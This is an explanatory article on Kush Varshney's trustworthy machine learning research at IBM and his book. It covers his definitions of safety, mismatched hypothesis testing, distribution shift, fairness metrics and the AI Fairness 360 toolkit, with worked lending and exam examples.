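# Kush Varshney's trustworthy machine learning programme at IBM Research and the book "Trustworthy Machine Learning"

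## What the programme and the book mean by trustworthy and safe

Trustworthy machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies what a learned model needs, beyond good average performance, before people can reasonably rely on it for decisions about loans, diagnoses or prison sentences. A learned model is a rule that software infers from examples, instead of one a programmer writes by hand. Kush R. Varshney, an electrical engineer, leads a research programme on the subject at IBM Research, and his book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* sets out the subject's main ideas.

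Varshney directs IBM's work on human-centred trustworthy AI. According to IBM Research, he and his team built the free software toolkits AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 and Uncertainty Quantification 360, and later the Granite Guardian models. From 2015 to 2023 he also co-directed Science for Social Good, an IBM initiative that works with charities and other outside organisations. According to his curriculum vitae (Varshney, 2026), he joined IBM in April 2010, straight from a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and became an IBM Fellow in April 2024. His thesis was on hypothesis testing, a core topic of signal processing, the engineering discipline that extracts decisions from noisy measurements. That training influences much of the work described below, in which he tends to treat a problem of trust as a problem of deciding well with the wrong probabilities.

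### The book

The technical publisher Manning began selling draft chapters of Varshney's book, then titled *Trust in Machine Learning* (2021), in February 2021. It estimated the length at 350 pages and expected to publish in spring 2022. The drafts were last updated in August 2021, and Manning's page for the book now carries a notice that the company will not publish it. Varshney published the book himself as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2022), which is 256 pages in print and free in electronic form. The host of ZenML's podcast episode *Trustworthy ML with Kush Varshney* (2022), from April of that year, had read the free version some months earlier.

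Varshney wrote the book for project managers, data scientists and other practitioners in high-stakes fields who "do not shy away from a little math". Each chapter follows one use case, a fictionalised version of a project he worked on, in a field such as financial services, health care or workforce management. Manning's draft chapter *Safety*, for example, opens at ThriveGuild, an invented peer-to-peer lender whose staff have not yet specified what their loan-approval system should do. Most of the chapter then covers probability theory, from expected value and entropy to Bayesian networks.

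One figure from the book, which Varshney (2022) reproduced in his May 2022 slides *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, maps the whole subject. It starts with the quality someone cares about, such as a borrower's reliability. Measurement turns that quality into something observable, sampling turns observations into raw data, preparation cleans the data, modelling produces predictions, and communication carries the predictions to a person. Most of a normal machine-learning course covers modelling, which is one of these five steps. Each step has its own threats. Social bias distorts measurement, samples can be unrepresentative or out of date, an attacker can poison the data, a model can fit badly, and the person who receives the predictions has cognitive biases.

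### Four attributes, borrowed from trust between people

In the computing magazine XRDS (2019), Varshney compared machine learning with the processed-food industry of the 1870s, when Henry Heinz sold his sauces in clear glass while competitors padded theirs with wood fibre and hid it in dark containers. He named six things that would give people similar trust in a model: robustness to changing data, robustness to poisoning, fairness, interpretability, transparency about the whole system, and use for social good. In *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020), he reduced trust to four dimensions: basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose.

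Varshney matched these to existing accounts of trust. Mishra, Maister and colleagues, and Sucher and Gupta had each described what makes people or organisations trustworthy. Toreini and colleagues, and Ashoori and Weisz, had done the same for AI. In the 2022 slides, Varshney set all five accounts side by side and added the technical properties he took to correspond to them.

| Account | Basic accuracy | Reliability | Human interaction | Aligned purpose |
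|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | competent | reliable | open | concerned |
| Maister and colleagues | credibility | reliability | intimacy | low self-orientation |
| Sucher and Gupta | competent | fair in the means it chooses | answerable for its whole impact | serves other people's interests alongside its own |
| Toreini and colleagues (AI) | ability | integrity | predictability | benevolence |
| Ashoori and Weisz (AI) | technical competence | reliability | understandability | personal attachment |
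| Technical properties | accuracy | robustness to distribution shift; fairness; robustness to attack | explainability; communication of uncertainty; transparency; value alignment | social good; empowerment |

The accuracy column fits better than the others. In *Trustworthy AI*, Varshney (2021) asked his audience whether they trusted the runner Eliud Kipchoge to run fast, and answered by citing 12 October 2019, the day Kipchoge covered the marathon distance in under two hours. In the other columns, predictability sounds more like reliability than openness, and a user's personal attachment to a product is very different from the product's benevolence. Fairness is under reliability, which only Sucher and Gupta's wording clearly supports. Value alignment, which many readers would look for under purpose, is under interaction because Varshney treats it as something people communicate to a machine.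 The table is best read as a useful way to sort the technical work, and it is weak evidence that trust itself has exactly four parts.

In the 2020 paper, Varshney holds that accuracy and reliability together make a machine-learning system safe, and that trust also requires interaction and purpose.

### What a learning algorithm minimises

In the most common kind of machine learning, each training example has *features*, which are the inputs, and a *label*, which is the desired output. In the credit example from XRDS, the features are an applicant's income, education and occupation, and the label records whether the applicant defaulted within three years. The algorithm searches a restricted set of functions for a function $h$ that predicts the label $y$ well from the features $x$. A *loss function* $L$ scores each prediction. The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or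 the square of the error when the label is a number.

Ideally the algorithm would find the $h$ with the lowest *risk*, the expected loss over everyone the model could meet:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[L(h(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the true probabilities of $X$ and $Y$. What the algorithm has is $m$ past cases, so it minimises the average loss on those, the *empirical risk*:

$$\hat{R}_m(h)=\frac{L(h(x_1),y_1)+L(h(x_2),y_2)+\dots+L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}$$

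With the 0-or-1 loss, the empirical risk is the share of training cases that $h$ gets wrong. As $m$ grows, it approaches the true risk. When $m$ is small, the algorithm can fit chance patterns in the sample, so practitioners limit how complicated $h$ may be. That limit builds in an assumption about what plausible rules look like, called an *inductive bias*.

### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

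The theory above uses the word risk but doesn't address safety. Engineers define safety by rules specific to each case, such as no lead paint on toys and no bend sharper than a set curve on roads. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney looked for a definition that would carry over to a new field, and found one in Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson's work on engineering safety. He and Homa Alemzadeh, who studies the safety of medical robots, then developed it at length in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which the journal *Big Data* published in 2017. The paper builds the definition in steps.

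Society can assign costs, such as a degree of illness, to a system's outcomes. An unwanted outcome is a *harm* only if its cost exceeds some threshold. In his talk *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?* at the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, Varshney used a wrong film recommendation as an example of an outcome below that threshold.

The ordinary loss function cannot measure harm in this sense, since it only compares a predicted label with the true one, regardless of who is involved. A spam filter incurs the same loss for blocking a message from your boss as for blocking a newsletter. What counts as harm also depends on whose interests are considered. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving solar-panel loans to poor households in rural India. Applicants want approval whatever their prospects, the lender wants to approve only those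 likely to repay, and society wants no group to be shut out. Using applicants' surnames, which in that region also signal religion and caste, raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair.

*Risk* is the expected loss from outcomes whose probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of those probabilities that more knowledge could in principle cure, even if nobody can practically gather it. Safety here means reducing both for harmful outcomes, which lowers the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones.

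Their example of an unexpected harm is a car on autopilot that drove into a truck without braking. The truck was high off the ground, white against a bright sky, and at an awkward angle across the road. The crash caused the first known death in more than 130 million miles driven with the system, so its average safety record had been excellent until then.

### Why a low average loss does not secure safety

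Minimising average loss addresses risk, and the authors credit it for that because few other engineering fields have a procedure that automatically lowers the probability of failure. They criticise it for what it leaves out.

Training data may come from a different distribution than the cases the model will meet. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know what it is, but often they do not. Varshney and Alemzadeh saw this problem in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some of the most predictive features traced back to staff of an acquired company, whose contracts had tied them to IBM for a fixed period. That pattern was real in the historical data but would not hold in future. The labels were also flawed because the training set counted every current employee as a stayer, including those about to leave.

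Even data from the right distribution can have gaps where it matters. The same project's data might include one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, and nobody else like that. The model has no evidence for such a person, so its prediction reflects only its inductive bias, yet the output may look normal.

The remaining gap arises when a model is applied to only a few cases. The theory guarantees a good average over endless future cases, while a hospital may apply a model to ten patients. If the model errs 5 per cent of the time, there is roughly a 9 per cent chance of two or more errors in ten patients, which is at least four times the expected error rate. Over a million clicks, an error rate that high would almost never occur. This is a sound reason not to summarise a handful of cases with an expected value, but it fits awkwardly under epistemic uncertainty. The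 9 per cent follows from a known probability, so by the authors' own definitions it reflects chance rather than ignorance.

### Four strategies from engineering

Möller and Hansson sorted the ways engineers achieve safety into four categories, and both safety papers discuss possible machine learning counterparts to each.

*Inherently safe design* eliminates a hazard. For example, filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen means the gas cannot burn. The counterpart in machine learning is to use models that people can read, and to drop features that do not cause the outcome, so that someone can find and remove a misleading pattern. In the resignation project, the team insisted on readable rules, which revealed the misleading pattern involving the acquired company. The authors accept that such constraints may reduce accuracy on standard tests.

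*Safety reserves* make a thing stronger than its expected load requires, like a boiler with an extra-thick wall. For machine learning, Varshney writes $\theta$ for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk any model could reach if $\theta$ were known. The designer then chooses the $h$ that keeps the worst shortfall small:

$$\min_h \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

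or does the same with the ratio of the two risks. Suppose a diagnostic model will meet either patients like those in its training data or a quite different population. Model A errs on 2 per cent of the familiar patients and 30 per cent of the different ones; model B errs on 5 and 10 per cent. If 2 and 10 per cent are the best achievable figures, A can fall short by 20 points and B by only 3. The rule selects B, and the price is three points of accuracy if the population turns out to be the familiar one.

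Varshney also counts fairness as a reserve, meaning that a protected group's risk of harm should stay within a fixed factor of everyone else's. His 2016 formula required the ratio of the protected group's harm to that of others to be at least 4/5, which set no upper limit on the group's harm. The version with Alemzadeh instead requires the ratio to be at most 5/4. As printed, however, it adds up harm over each group without dividing by the group's size, so a small minority could suffer several times the harm per person and still meet the limit. In the Carnegie talk, Varshney spoke of conditional risks, which do account for group size.

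*Safe fail* means a system stays safe when it stops working as intended. A train has a dead man's switch, which halts it if the driver lets go. A model can likewise decline to predict and hand the case to a person, if there is time. A surgical robot or a car that must act within milliseconds can only stop in some reasonable way.

*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the core of the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose software interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes in setting up data and tests. They also propose releasing data as well as code, because a model's behaviour depends on both.

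By 2022 Varshney had changed the scheme slightly, pairing both safety reserves and safe fail with methods for measuring a model's uncertainty. In his example of a reserve, a system that counts crowds reports how far off it might be, and the organisers keep attendance far enough below the venue's capacity to allow for that error. People now apply the margin when they use the result, instead of building it into the training formula, which is easier to put into practice and leaves more to their judgement.

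### Can uncertainty be told apart from risk?

Followers of Bayesian decision theory reject the definition's distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty. They hold that a person who does not know the probabilities can still have degrees of belief about them, and can average over those beliefs to get a single expected cost, which makes epistemic uncertainty just more risk. Varshney has acknowledged this objection from the start. He keeps the distinction in both papers, citing Möller rather than arguing for it.

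Of the two models above, a Bayesian who gives the different population a 10 per cent chance picks A, expecting 4.8 per cent errors from it and 5.5 per cent from B. Once the chance passes about 13 per cent, the Bayesian picks B. So the dispute matters when nobody could defend 10 per cent over 15, which is common with a new hospital or a new country. The Bayesian can answer that whoever picks B is acting as if the chance were above 13 per cent, and may as well state that assumption. The worst-case rule and the Bayesian method share a more practical weakness, which is that someone must first list the possible values of $\theta$. Neither protects against a white truck under a bright sky if no one thought to include it. The definition relies on the other strategies for that, especially safe fail and human inspection.

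A different challenge, from Carnegie Mellon University course material, is that reliable components are usually not enough for safety, because accidents often arise from unforeseen interactions among parts that each work. Varshney means more by reliability than an absence of defects, and he and Alemzadeh describe models as components of larger social and technical systems. But their formulas include only one function $h$ and one unknown $\theta$, with no term for two sound parts that fail together. Alemzadeh's study of 14 years of American reports on surgical robots supports the systems view, because the incidents often combined a faulty instrument, an action by the surgeon and the patient's medical history.

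### Where the threshold for harm falls

The 2016 paper divided applications into two types. Type A included medical diagnosis, loans and sentencing, where errors are grave, data may be unrepresentative and predictions are few. Type B included news ranking, video compression and speech transcription, where an error does little harm and data is plentiful. The paper held that minimising average loss was enough for Type B. Varshney and Alemzadeh kept this view for what they called data products, such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filters. They considered the case of a person who sees advertisements for lower-paid jobs and ends up with a poorer life, but set it aside as a "delayed and only hypothetical consequence".

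That judgement is harder to defend now. Newer CMU lecture slides use teenage depression caused by social media that optimise for clicks as a stock example of a side effect that raises safety issues. The slides don't establish that the effect is real, but they do show that teachers of the subject now treat such harms as a safety matter. The 2016 definition also assigns costs to sets of events as well as to single ones, so a thousand small nudges could together exceed the threshold. Excluding them required a test of immediacy that the definition does not contain. The other argument, that billions of data points leave little uncertainty, holds for clicks, but a company that measures only clicks can still know little about how its product affects people's health.

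Varshney later widened his subject without changing his definition of safety. Manning said the draft would cover filter bubbles and malicious deepfakes as unintended consequences. But the draft's safety chapter still starts from harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty, and the slides of May 2022 still exclude minor unwanted events.

The threshold also bears on whether safety and ethics are the same thing, the question in the title of Varshney's Carnegie talk. He quoted a Sanskrit maxim, *ahimsa paramo dharmah*, which he took to mean that avoiding harm comes first, and he put the question to the ethicists in the room without answering it himself. His four attributes imply that safety and ethics differ, since purpose lies outside safety. A surveillance system could be accurate, robust and even-handed and still serve an end that its subjects reject. In the same talk, however, he proposed that practitioners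 encode all of society's values in the loss function. If they could, every wrong would count towards the loss, and the only remaining difference would be where the threshold lies.

Either way, somebody has to set the costs, and the definition assigns that task to "society", as if society had one view. Varshney later co-authored a criticism of this kind. *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, 2023) warns that objective indicators of trustworthiness, written for auditors and regulators, may formalise the outlook of the privileged.

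## Reliability under distribution shift, unfair bias and tampered data

Reliability, the second of Varshney's four attributes, covers changes in the data, unfair treatment of groups, and deliberate tampering, which researchers usually study separately. In his 2020 paper on mismatched detection, Varshney treats them as a single problem, in which a decision rule built for one set of probabilities is applied under another. A theory from signal processing, *mismatched hypothesis testing*, already describes how well such a rule performs.

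### A rule built for the wrong probabilities

Suppose a lender must decide from evidence $x$ whether an applicant will repay (1) or default (0). Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of applicants who would repay and default, and let $f(x|1)$ and $f(x|0)$ measure how common evidence like $x$ is among repayers and among defaulters. The rule with the lowest expected cost accepts the applicant when

$$\frac{f(x|1)}{f(x|0)}\;\ge\;\frac{p_0\times\text{cost of a false alarm}}{p_1\times\text{cost of a miss}}$$

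A false alarm here means lending to someone who defaults, and a miss means refusing someone who would have repaid. The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours repayment. The right side is the threshold it has to reach.

If the two costs are equal and half of the applicants in the training data repaid, the threshold is 1. If only a tenth of applicants repay once the rule is in use, the correct threshold is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A lender still using the training figures would accept an applicant with a ratio of 4 and estimate the probability of repayment at 80 per cent. The true probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 per cent, so the lender should reject the applicant.

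The overall loss depends on how well the evidence separates defaulters from repayers. Suppose a tenth of applicants repay, and the evidence is a single score that follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 among defaulters and 4 among repayers. The old rule accepts scores of 2 and above and misclassifies 2.3 per cent of all applicants. The correct rule accepts scores above about 2.55 and misclassifies 1.2 per cent.

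An attacker can cause the same mistake on purpose through *data poisoning*. Suppose the lender's records hold 900 defaults and 100 repayments, and the attacker adds 800 invented repayments that resemble the real ones. The lender now estimates that half of all applicants repay, and sets the threshold at 1 instead of 9. Unfairness fits the scheme when measurement distorts the evidence about one group, making the lender's estimate of $f$ for that group differ from what a fair measurement would give.

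The same mathematics covers all three cases, but they differ in how the right probabilities could be found. After a shift, they can be learned from later repayments. A poisoner chooses false figures to do damage, so the typical loss is a poor estimate of the actual one. For fairness, nobody can determine from later data what an undistorted measurement would have been, so someone has to argue for an answer. The mathematics fits attacks at the time of use even less well. In these attacks, someone alters an input slightly until the decision flips, which can work even against a rule built for exactly the right population. Resistance to such attacks is called *adversarial robustness*.

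### From a person's reliability to a row of data

Probabilities often go wrong before anyone trains a model, during the measurement, sampling and preparation steps on the book's map of the subject. Varshney (2020) applied an earlier version of that map to the solar-credit project in rural India in *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Households there paid for solar power as they went. The model had to predict which applicants would pay in full and unlock their systems, and whose systems the company would have to repossess.

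An applicant's reliability as a payer belongs to the *construct space*, which nobody can observe directly. Social bias enters between the construct space and the *observed space* of recordable facts. For instance, a steady earner whose family has always dealt in cash might look no better on a form than someone with no income.

Population bias enters on the way to the *raw data space* if the sample leaves some people out. For example, a lender normally learns about repayment only from applicants it approved. Temporal bias enters if conditions change after the data is collected, as they could after a failed harvest. Preparation then produces the *prepared data space*, where an analyst's choices can add bias and an attacker can poison the records.

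One such choice is keeping the applicant's surname, which signals religion and caste. Varshney also warned about recoding the outcome, giving the example of health plans that select patients for extra care. If a plan used past spending to represent medical need, patients who had struggled to get treatment would look healthier than they were. Before any of these steps, he recommended that the team ask a diverse panel whether the problem is the right one to solve and whether solving it would cause injustice.

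### Correcting for a shift

Manning's *Distribution shift*, a draft chapter of the book, divides the remedies into adaptation, used when the new conditions are known or can be estimated, and robustness, used when they are not. It covers three kinds of shift. In *prior probability shift*, only the shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ change, as in the lender's case. In *covariate shift*, different kinds of people apply, but people with the same features behave as before. In *concept drift*, the link between features and outcome changes.

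The standard adaptation to covariate shift is to reweight the training data. As the lecture University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024) sets out, each example gets the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the distribution in use and $p$ the one in training. The weighted average loss in training then equals the average loss in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(h(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_p[w(X)\,L(h(X),Y)]$$

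For a prior probability shift, the weights depend on the label instead. The lender's repayers get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the defaulters get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, nine times as much, which moves the threshold from 1 to 9. Reweighting can't provide evidence about people missing from the training data, and when such people are present but rare, a few records get very large weights. Concept drift generally requires new labels.

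When nobody knows the new conditions, the designer can use the worst-case rule, one of Varshney and Alemzadeh's safety reserves. Suppose the lender knows only that between 10 and 50 per cent of applicants will repay. A cut-off score of about 2.24 keeps the error within roughly 0.3 percentage points of the lowest achievable anywhere in that range. With the old cut-off of 2, the error could be 1.1 points above the lowest achievable, and with 2.55 it could be 1.7 points above.

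The corresponding reserve for fairness caps one group's risk of harm at 5/4 of another's. If wrongful refusals harm 8 per cent of one group, they may harm at most 10 per cent of the other. But a model that meets this limit in training can still exceed it in use. Thomas, Niekum and colleagues point out that earlier methods' fairness guarantees often don't hold when the proportions of subgroups change, and they propose a class of algorithms called Shifty to address this problem.

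*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where the outcome rate changes by different amounts in different groups. Suppose half the loan applicants in each of two groups would repay, and a model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would default. It approves half of each group. If the repayment rate in one group then falls to 10 per cent, the model's error rates for that group stay the same, but its approval rate falls to 18 per cent. The two groups' approval rates now differ by 32 percentage points, which someone checking only error rates would not notice.

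### AI Fairness 360

IBM's main software for measuring and reducing such gaps is AI Fairness 360, a free Python toolkit. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues introduced it in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) with more than 71 metrics and nine methods for reducing bias. The user first names a *protected attribute* (such as race or sex), the historically favoured group, and the favourable outcome.

*Group* metrics compare outcomes between groups. The *disparate impact ratio* divides the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the advantaged group's, so 1 means parity, and the *statistical parity difference* subtracts one rate from the other. The *equal opportunity difference* does the same subtraction, but only for people who merit a favourable decision. The *average odds difference* averages that gap with the gap for people who do not merit one. *Individual* metrics, such as consistency, measure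 whether similar people get similar outcomes.

The methods differ in which part of the process the user is able to change.

| Stage | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing (the training data) | Reweighing | Weights examples by group and outcome |
| | Optimised pre-processing | Edits features and labels, with a limit on how far it distorts individual records |
| | Learning fair representations | Re-encodes the records so as to hide the protected attribute |
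| | Disparate impact remover | Edits feature values but keeps the ranking within each group |
| In-processing (the training) | Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model so that a second model cannot guess the group from its predictions |
| | Prejudice remover | Adds a penalty for discrimination to the loss |
| Post-processing (the predictions) | Equalised odds | Flips some decisions at random to bring the groups' error rates together |
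| | Calibrated equalised odds | Does the same for models with calibrated scores |
| | Reject option classification | Decides close cases in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other |

Despite its name, the last method never hands a case to a person, so it differs from the reject option among the safe-fail strategies.

Reweighing gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Suppose a lender approved 30 of 100 people in one group and 60 of 100 in another, a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. The first group is half of the applicants, and 45 per cent of all applicants got loans. If group and outcome were unrelated, approved members of the first group would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5 per cent of the data. They actually make up 15 per cent, so their weight is 22.5 /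 15 = 1.5.

| | Approved | Weight | Weighted count | Refused | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 1.5 | 45 | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |
| Second group | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 45 per cent in the weighted data, so a model trained on it is less likely to treat them differently. The arithmetic closely resembles the correction for shift, which moves the model towards the population it will be used on. Fairness weights instead move it towards a population in which the groups do equally well, whether or not that population exists. If biased loan officers produced the original gap, the weights counteract that bias. If the gap reflects real differences in repayment, the lender has deliberately chosen training data that doesn't match its applicants and needs a reason for doing so.

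Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine methods on three standard datasets: 45,222 census records used to predict income, 6,167 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data on reoffending, and 1,000 German credit applicants. They split each dataset at random 25 times into training, validation and test portions, and trained logistic regressions, random forests and a neural network. On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimised pre-processing made predictions much fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness considerably, but it reduced accuracy significantly, and Bellamy and colleagues called it brittle. The two equalised-odds methods had little effect. Results on COMPAS were more mixed. Fairness scores varied between splits far more than accuracy did, most of all on the small German dataset, so a single fairness score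 from a thousand records is not very reliable.

### Metrics that cannot all hold

The choice among the 71 metrics matters because some of them conflict. Suppose the lender in the reweighing example had approved exactly the applicants who could repay, 30 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. A perfect predictor would make no errors in either group, but its disparate impact ratio would be 0.5. To approve 45 per cent of each group, the lender must accept at least 15 people in the first who will default and refuse at least 15 in the second who would repay. If it makes only those errors, every applicant in the first group who would repay gets a loan, compared with three-quarters of those in the second.

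Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2017. The paper on the toolkit cites it, along with the public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. The paper treats that dispute as fundamentally a disagreement about the right metric. IBM supplies many metrics and lets users choose based on their knowledge of the subject and their "worldview". Users who trust the recorded outcomes have reason to prefer equal opportunity, while those who think social bias has corrupted the outcomes have reason to prefer equal approval rates. This describes the choice fairly, but IBM's approach leaves a political decision to whoever runs the software.

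### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Dutta, Wei and colleagues, including Varshney, used mismatched hypothesis testing to argue that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on the data used to measure accuracy (*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, 2019; ICML 2020). Many other papers treat the trade-off as a given.

Their example uses exam scores, again with bell curves and a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people 4. In the unprivileged group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the two kinds of candidate less well. The authors measure separability by *Chernoff information*:

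$$C(P_0,P_1)=-\min_{0<u<1}\log\sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u}P_1(x)^{u}$$

Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the score distributions of unqualified and qualified people. The best rule's error is at most $e^{-C}$, so a larger $C$ means a smaller maximum error. $C$ is 2 for the privileged group and 9/8 for the other. The bound is loose at this scale. For the second group it allows an error of 32 per cent, while the best rule's error is 6.7 per cent. The bound therefore ranks the groups correctly but is a poor guide to their real error rates.

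With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged one. At these marks, the test wrongly fails 2.3 per cent of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7 per cent in the unprivileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's mark to 2 removes that gap, but the test then passes 16 per cent of that group's unqualified candidates, and its overall error for the group rises from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent. Raising the privileged group's mark to 2.5 instead also removes the gap, but makes that group's results worse. On the data as given, closing the gap therefore reduces accuracy, and the paper's first theorem shows that this trade-off arises whenever the groups differ in separability.

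The second theorem shows that there are always "ideal" distributions for the unprivileged group under which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, these are the privileged group's distributions. The paper concludes that accuracy on biased data is the wrong target. The theorem gives that conclusion limited support, because it constructs the ideal distributions so that the fair rule comes out best. It does not show that they describe what the exam failed to measure, and the paper accepts that they are not unique. The main analysis also assumes correct labels and equal shares of qualified people in both groups, which leaves out the differences that make fairness metrics conflict.

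Their third theorem, which is more directly useful, shows that collecting another feature improves separability exactly when that feature carries information about the outcome that the existing ones don't. For example, adding a second score that averages 1 for the unprivileged group's unqualified members and 2 for its qualified members raises the group's Chernoff information from 1.125 to 1.25 and lowers its best achievable error from 6.7 to 5.7 per cent. They answer the objection that this burdens people already at a disadvantage by arguing that job applicants generally want an interview and patients in pain want more tests, and that an institution can collect the extra data from everyone.

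### Measuring several properties at once

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) tested how these properties interact. They trained gradient boosting, random forest, logistic regression and neural network models on each of eight datasets, which ranged from 303 heart patients to 1.1 million American mortgage applications. They split seven of the datasets to create a distribution shift, for example by training on city households in Mexico and testing on rural ones. They then repeated the experiments after reweighing the training data.

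No kind of model did well on every measure. Gradient boosting had the best accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, but explanations of its predictions were among the least faithful. On the mortgage data its disparate impact ratio was 0.95, while logistic regression's was 0.25. The lenders' own decisions had a ratio of about 0.91, so logistic regression greatly widened a modest gap. Whether the lenders' decisions pass a fairness test depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals. Lenders approved 94.1 per cent of White applicants and 85.7 per cent of Black applicants, which comfortably passes a four-fifths test. They refused 5.9 and 14.3 per cent respectively, and if refusal is the harm, that ratio of 2.4 is nearly twice the 5/4 cap.

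Reweighing substantially reduced bias on every dataset, though random forests typically benefited less than the other models. Accuracy fell little for gradient boosting and random forests but often fell more for neural networks. Reweighing also tended to lower adversarial robustness, measured as the average smallest change to an input that flips the decision. Findings elsewhere are mixed. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) covers one study in which training against attacks created severe gaps in accuracy between groups, and another in which methods that certify robustness improved fairness.

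Under distribution shift, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent for some models on three datasets, and fairness "suffered a lot". One possible reason is that the income gap between White people and others reversed in the shifted census data. Among people from the United States, 26.9 per cent of White people and 13.9 per cent of others earned over $50,000. Among people born elsewhere, who made up the shifted data, the figures were 17.4 and 23 per cent. A correction that raised predictions for non-White people would narrow the gap in the first population and widen it in the second.

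Some of the study's results are based on little data. The shifted German set has 37 people, and each robustness score comes from 20 records per run. The printed formula for balanced accuracy averages how often positive and negative predictions are right, whereas the usual formula averages how often the model recognises actual positives and negatives. If the code matches the printed formula, the paper's rankings on that measure should be interpreted accordingly.

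### Objections to fairness by toolkit

Practitioners can find so much choice hard to use. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that AI Fairness 360 is often commended for its breadth and depth. But in an early web demonstration, IBM's designers asked users to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics, and even people familiar with AI found it overwhelming. So the designers cut the opening choice to one of three datasets. This made the demonstration easier, but someone with a real lending problem still has to make the decisions the designers removed.

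A deeper objection is that a toolkit treats a social problem as a property of a dataset. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* holds that only a small fraction of possible fairness interventions can be implemented as technical fixes. *Fairness*, a chapter from a Carnegie Mellon course, adds that fairness concerns the whole system and its users, and that discussing it is often political because the people involved want different things.

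IBM's researchers concede much of this. Bellamy and colleagues wrote that their metrics deal with distributive justice, meaning who receives which benefits, and "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness". They said the toolkit lacked, for example, a way to address compensation for past harm. In *Pioneering AI Fairness and Decolonial Perspectives with Kush Varshney*, an episode of the podcast Humans of AI, Varshney advised product teams to take no shortcuts and to build checks into every stage, starting with how they frame the problem. He also said that his team's work had produced the first bias-mitigation algorithm in an enterprise-grade commercial product.

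His best example of going beyond the dataset is a project on court fines in Jefferson County, Alabama, with the non-profit Alabama Appleseed. The team used software to search sentencing records for groups that received unusually high fines, and found patterns related to race and neighbourhood. According to Varshney, the local judiciary was then starting a pilot that let defendants settle a case by paying $100 immediately. The proposed remedy was a change in court practice, which is the kind of intervention the critics want more of.

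IBM's fairness research continued after the toolkit's release. Varshney's *Publications and Patents* lists a 2022 method for reducing the influence of biased training examples without retraining the model, and a 2023 paper on "practitioner-friendly" bias mitigation. Most entries from 2024 and 2025 are about large language models.

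## Explanations, stated uncertainty and documentation

Human interaction, the third of Varshney's four attributes, concerns what happens after a model makes a prediction. In most high-stakes uses, a person receives the prediction and makes the final decision. In his 2022 slides, Varshney treats this as a communication problem, because that person has their own observations. For example, a loan officer may have met the applicant and noticed something that no form records. On this view, the important measure is the combined accuracy of the person and the model, which depends partly on how much information the person gets from the model's output.

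### What a graded answer adds

*Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) analysed teams of a person and a machine using distributed detection, the theory of sensors that each observe part of the evidence and can exchange only short messages. In the paper's model, the machine calculates a likelihood ratio from its evidence, rounds it to one of $K$ levels and sends that level to the person. The person multiplies the ratio for that level by the ratio for their own evidence, and compares the product with the usual threshold. Two levels, meaning yes or no, represent a black box, while three or more represent an interpretable model.

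Suppose half of a lender's applicants would repay and both kinds of error cost the same, so the threshold is 1. A three-level model might sort 100 repayers and 100 defaulters like this:

| Message | Repayers | Defaulters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong yes | 54 | 6 | 9 |
| Weak yes | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| No | 10 | 70 | 0.14 |

A two-level model merges the strong and weak yeses into a bare "yes", which covers 90 repayers and 30 defaulters and has a ratio of 3. Suppose the loan officer doubts an applicant, and her evidence has a ratio of 0.4. The product after a bare yes is 1.2, so she accepts the applicant. With a three-level model, she still accepts after a strong yes, where the product is 3.6, but correctly refuses after a weak yes, where it is 0.6.

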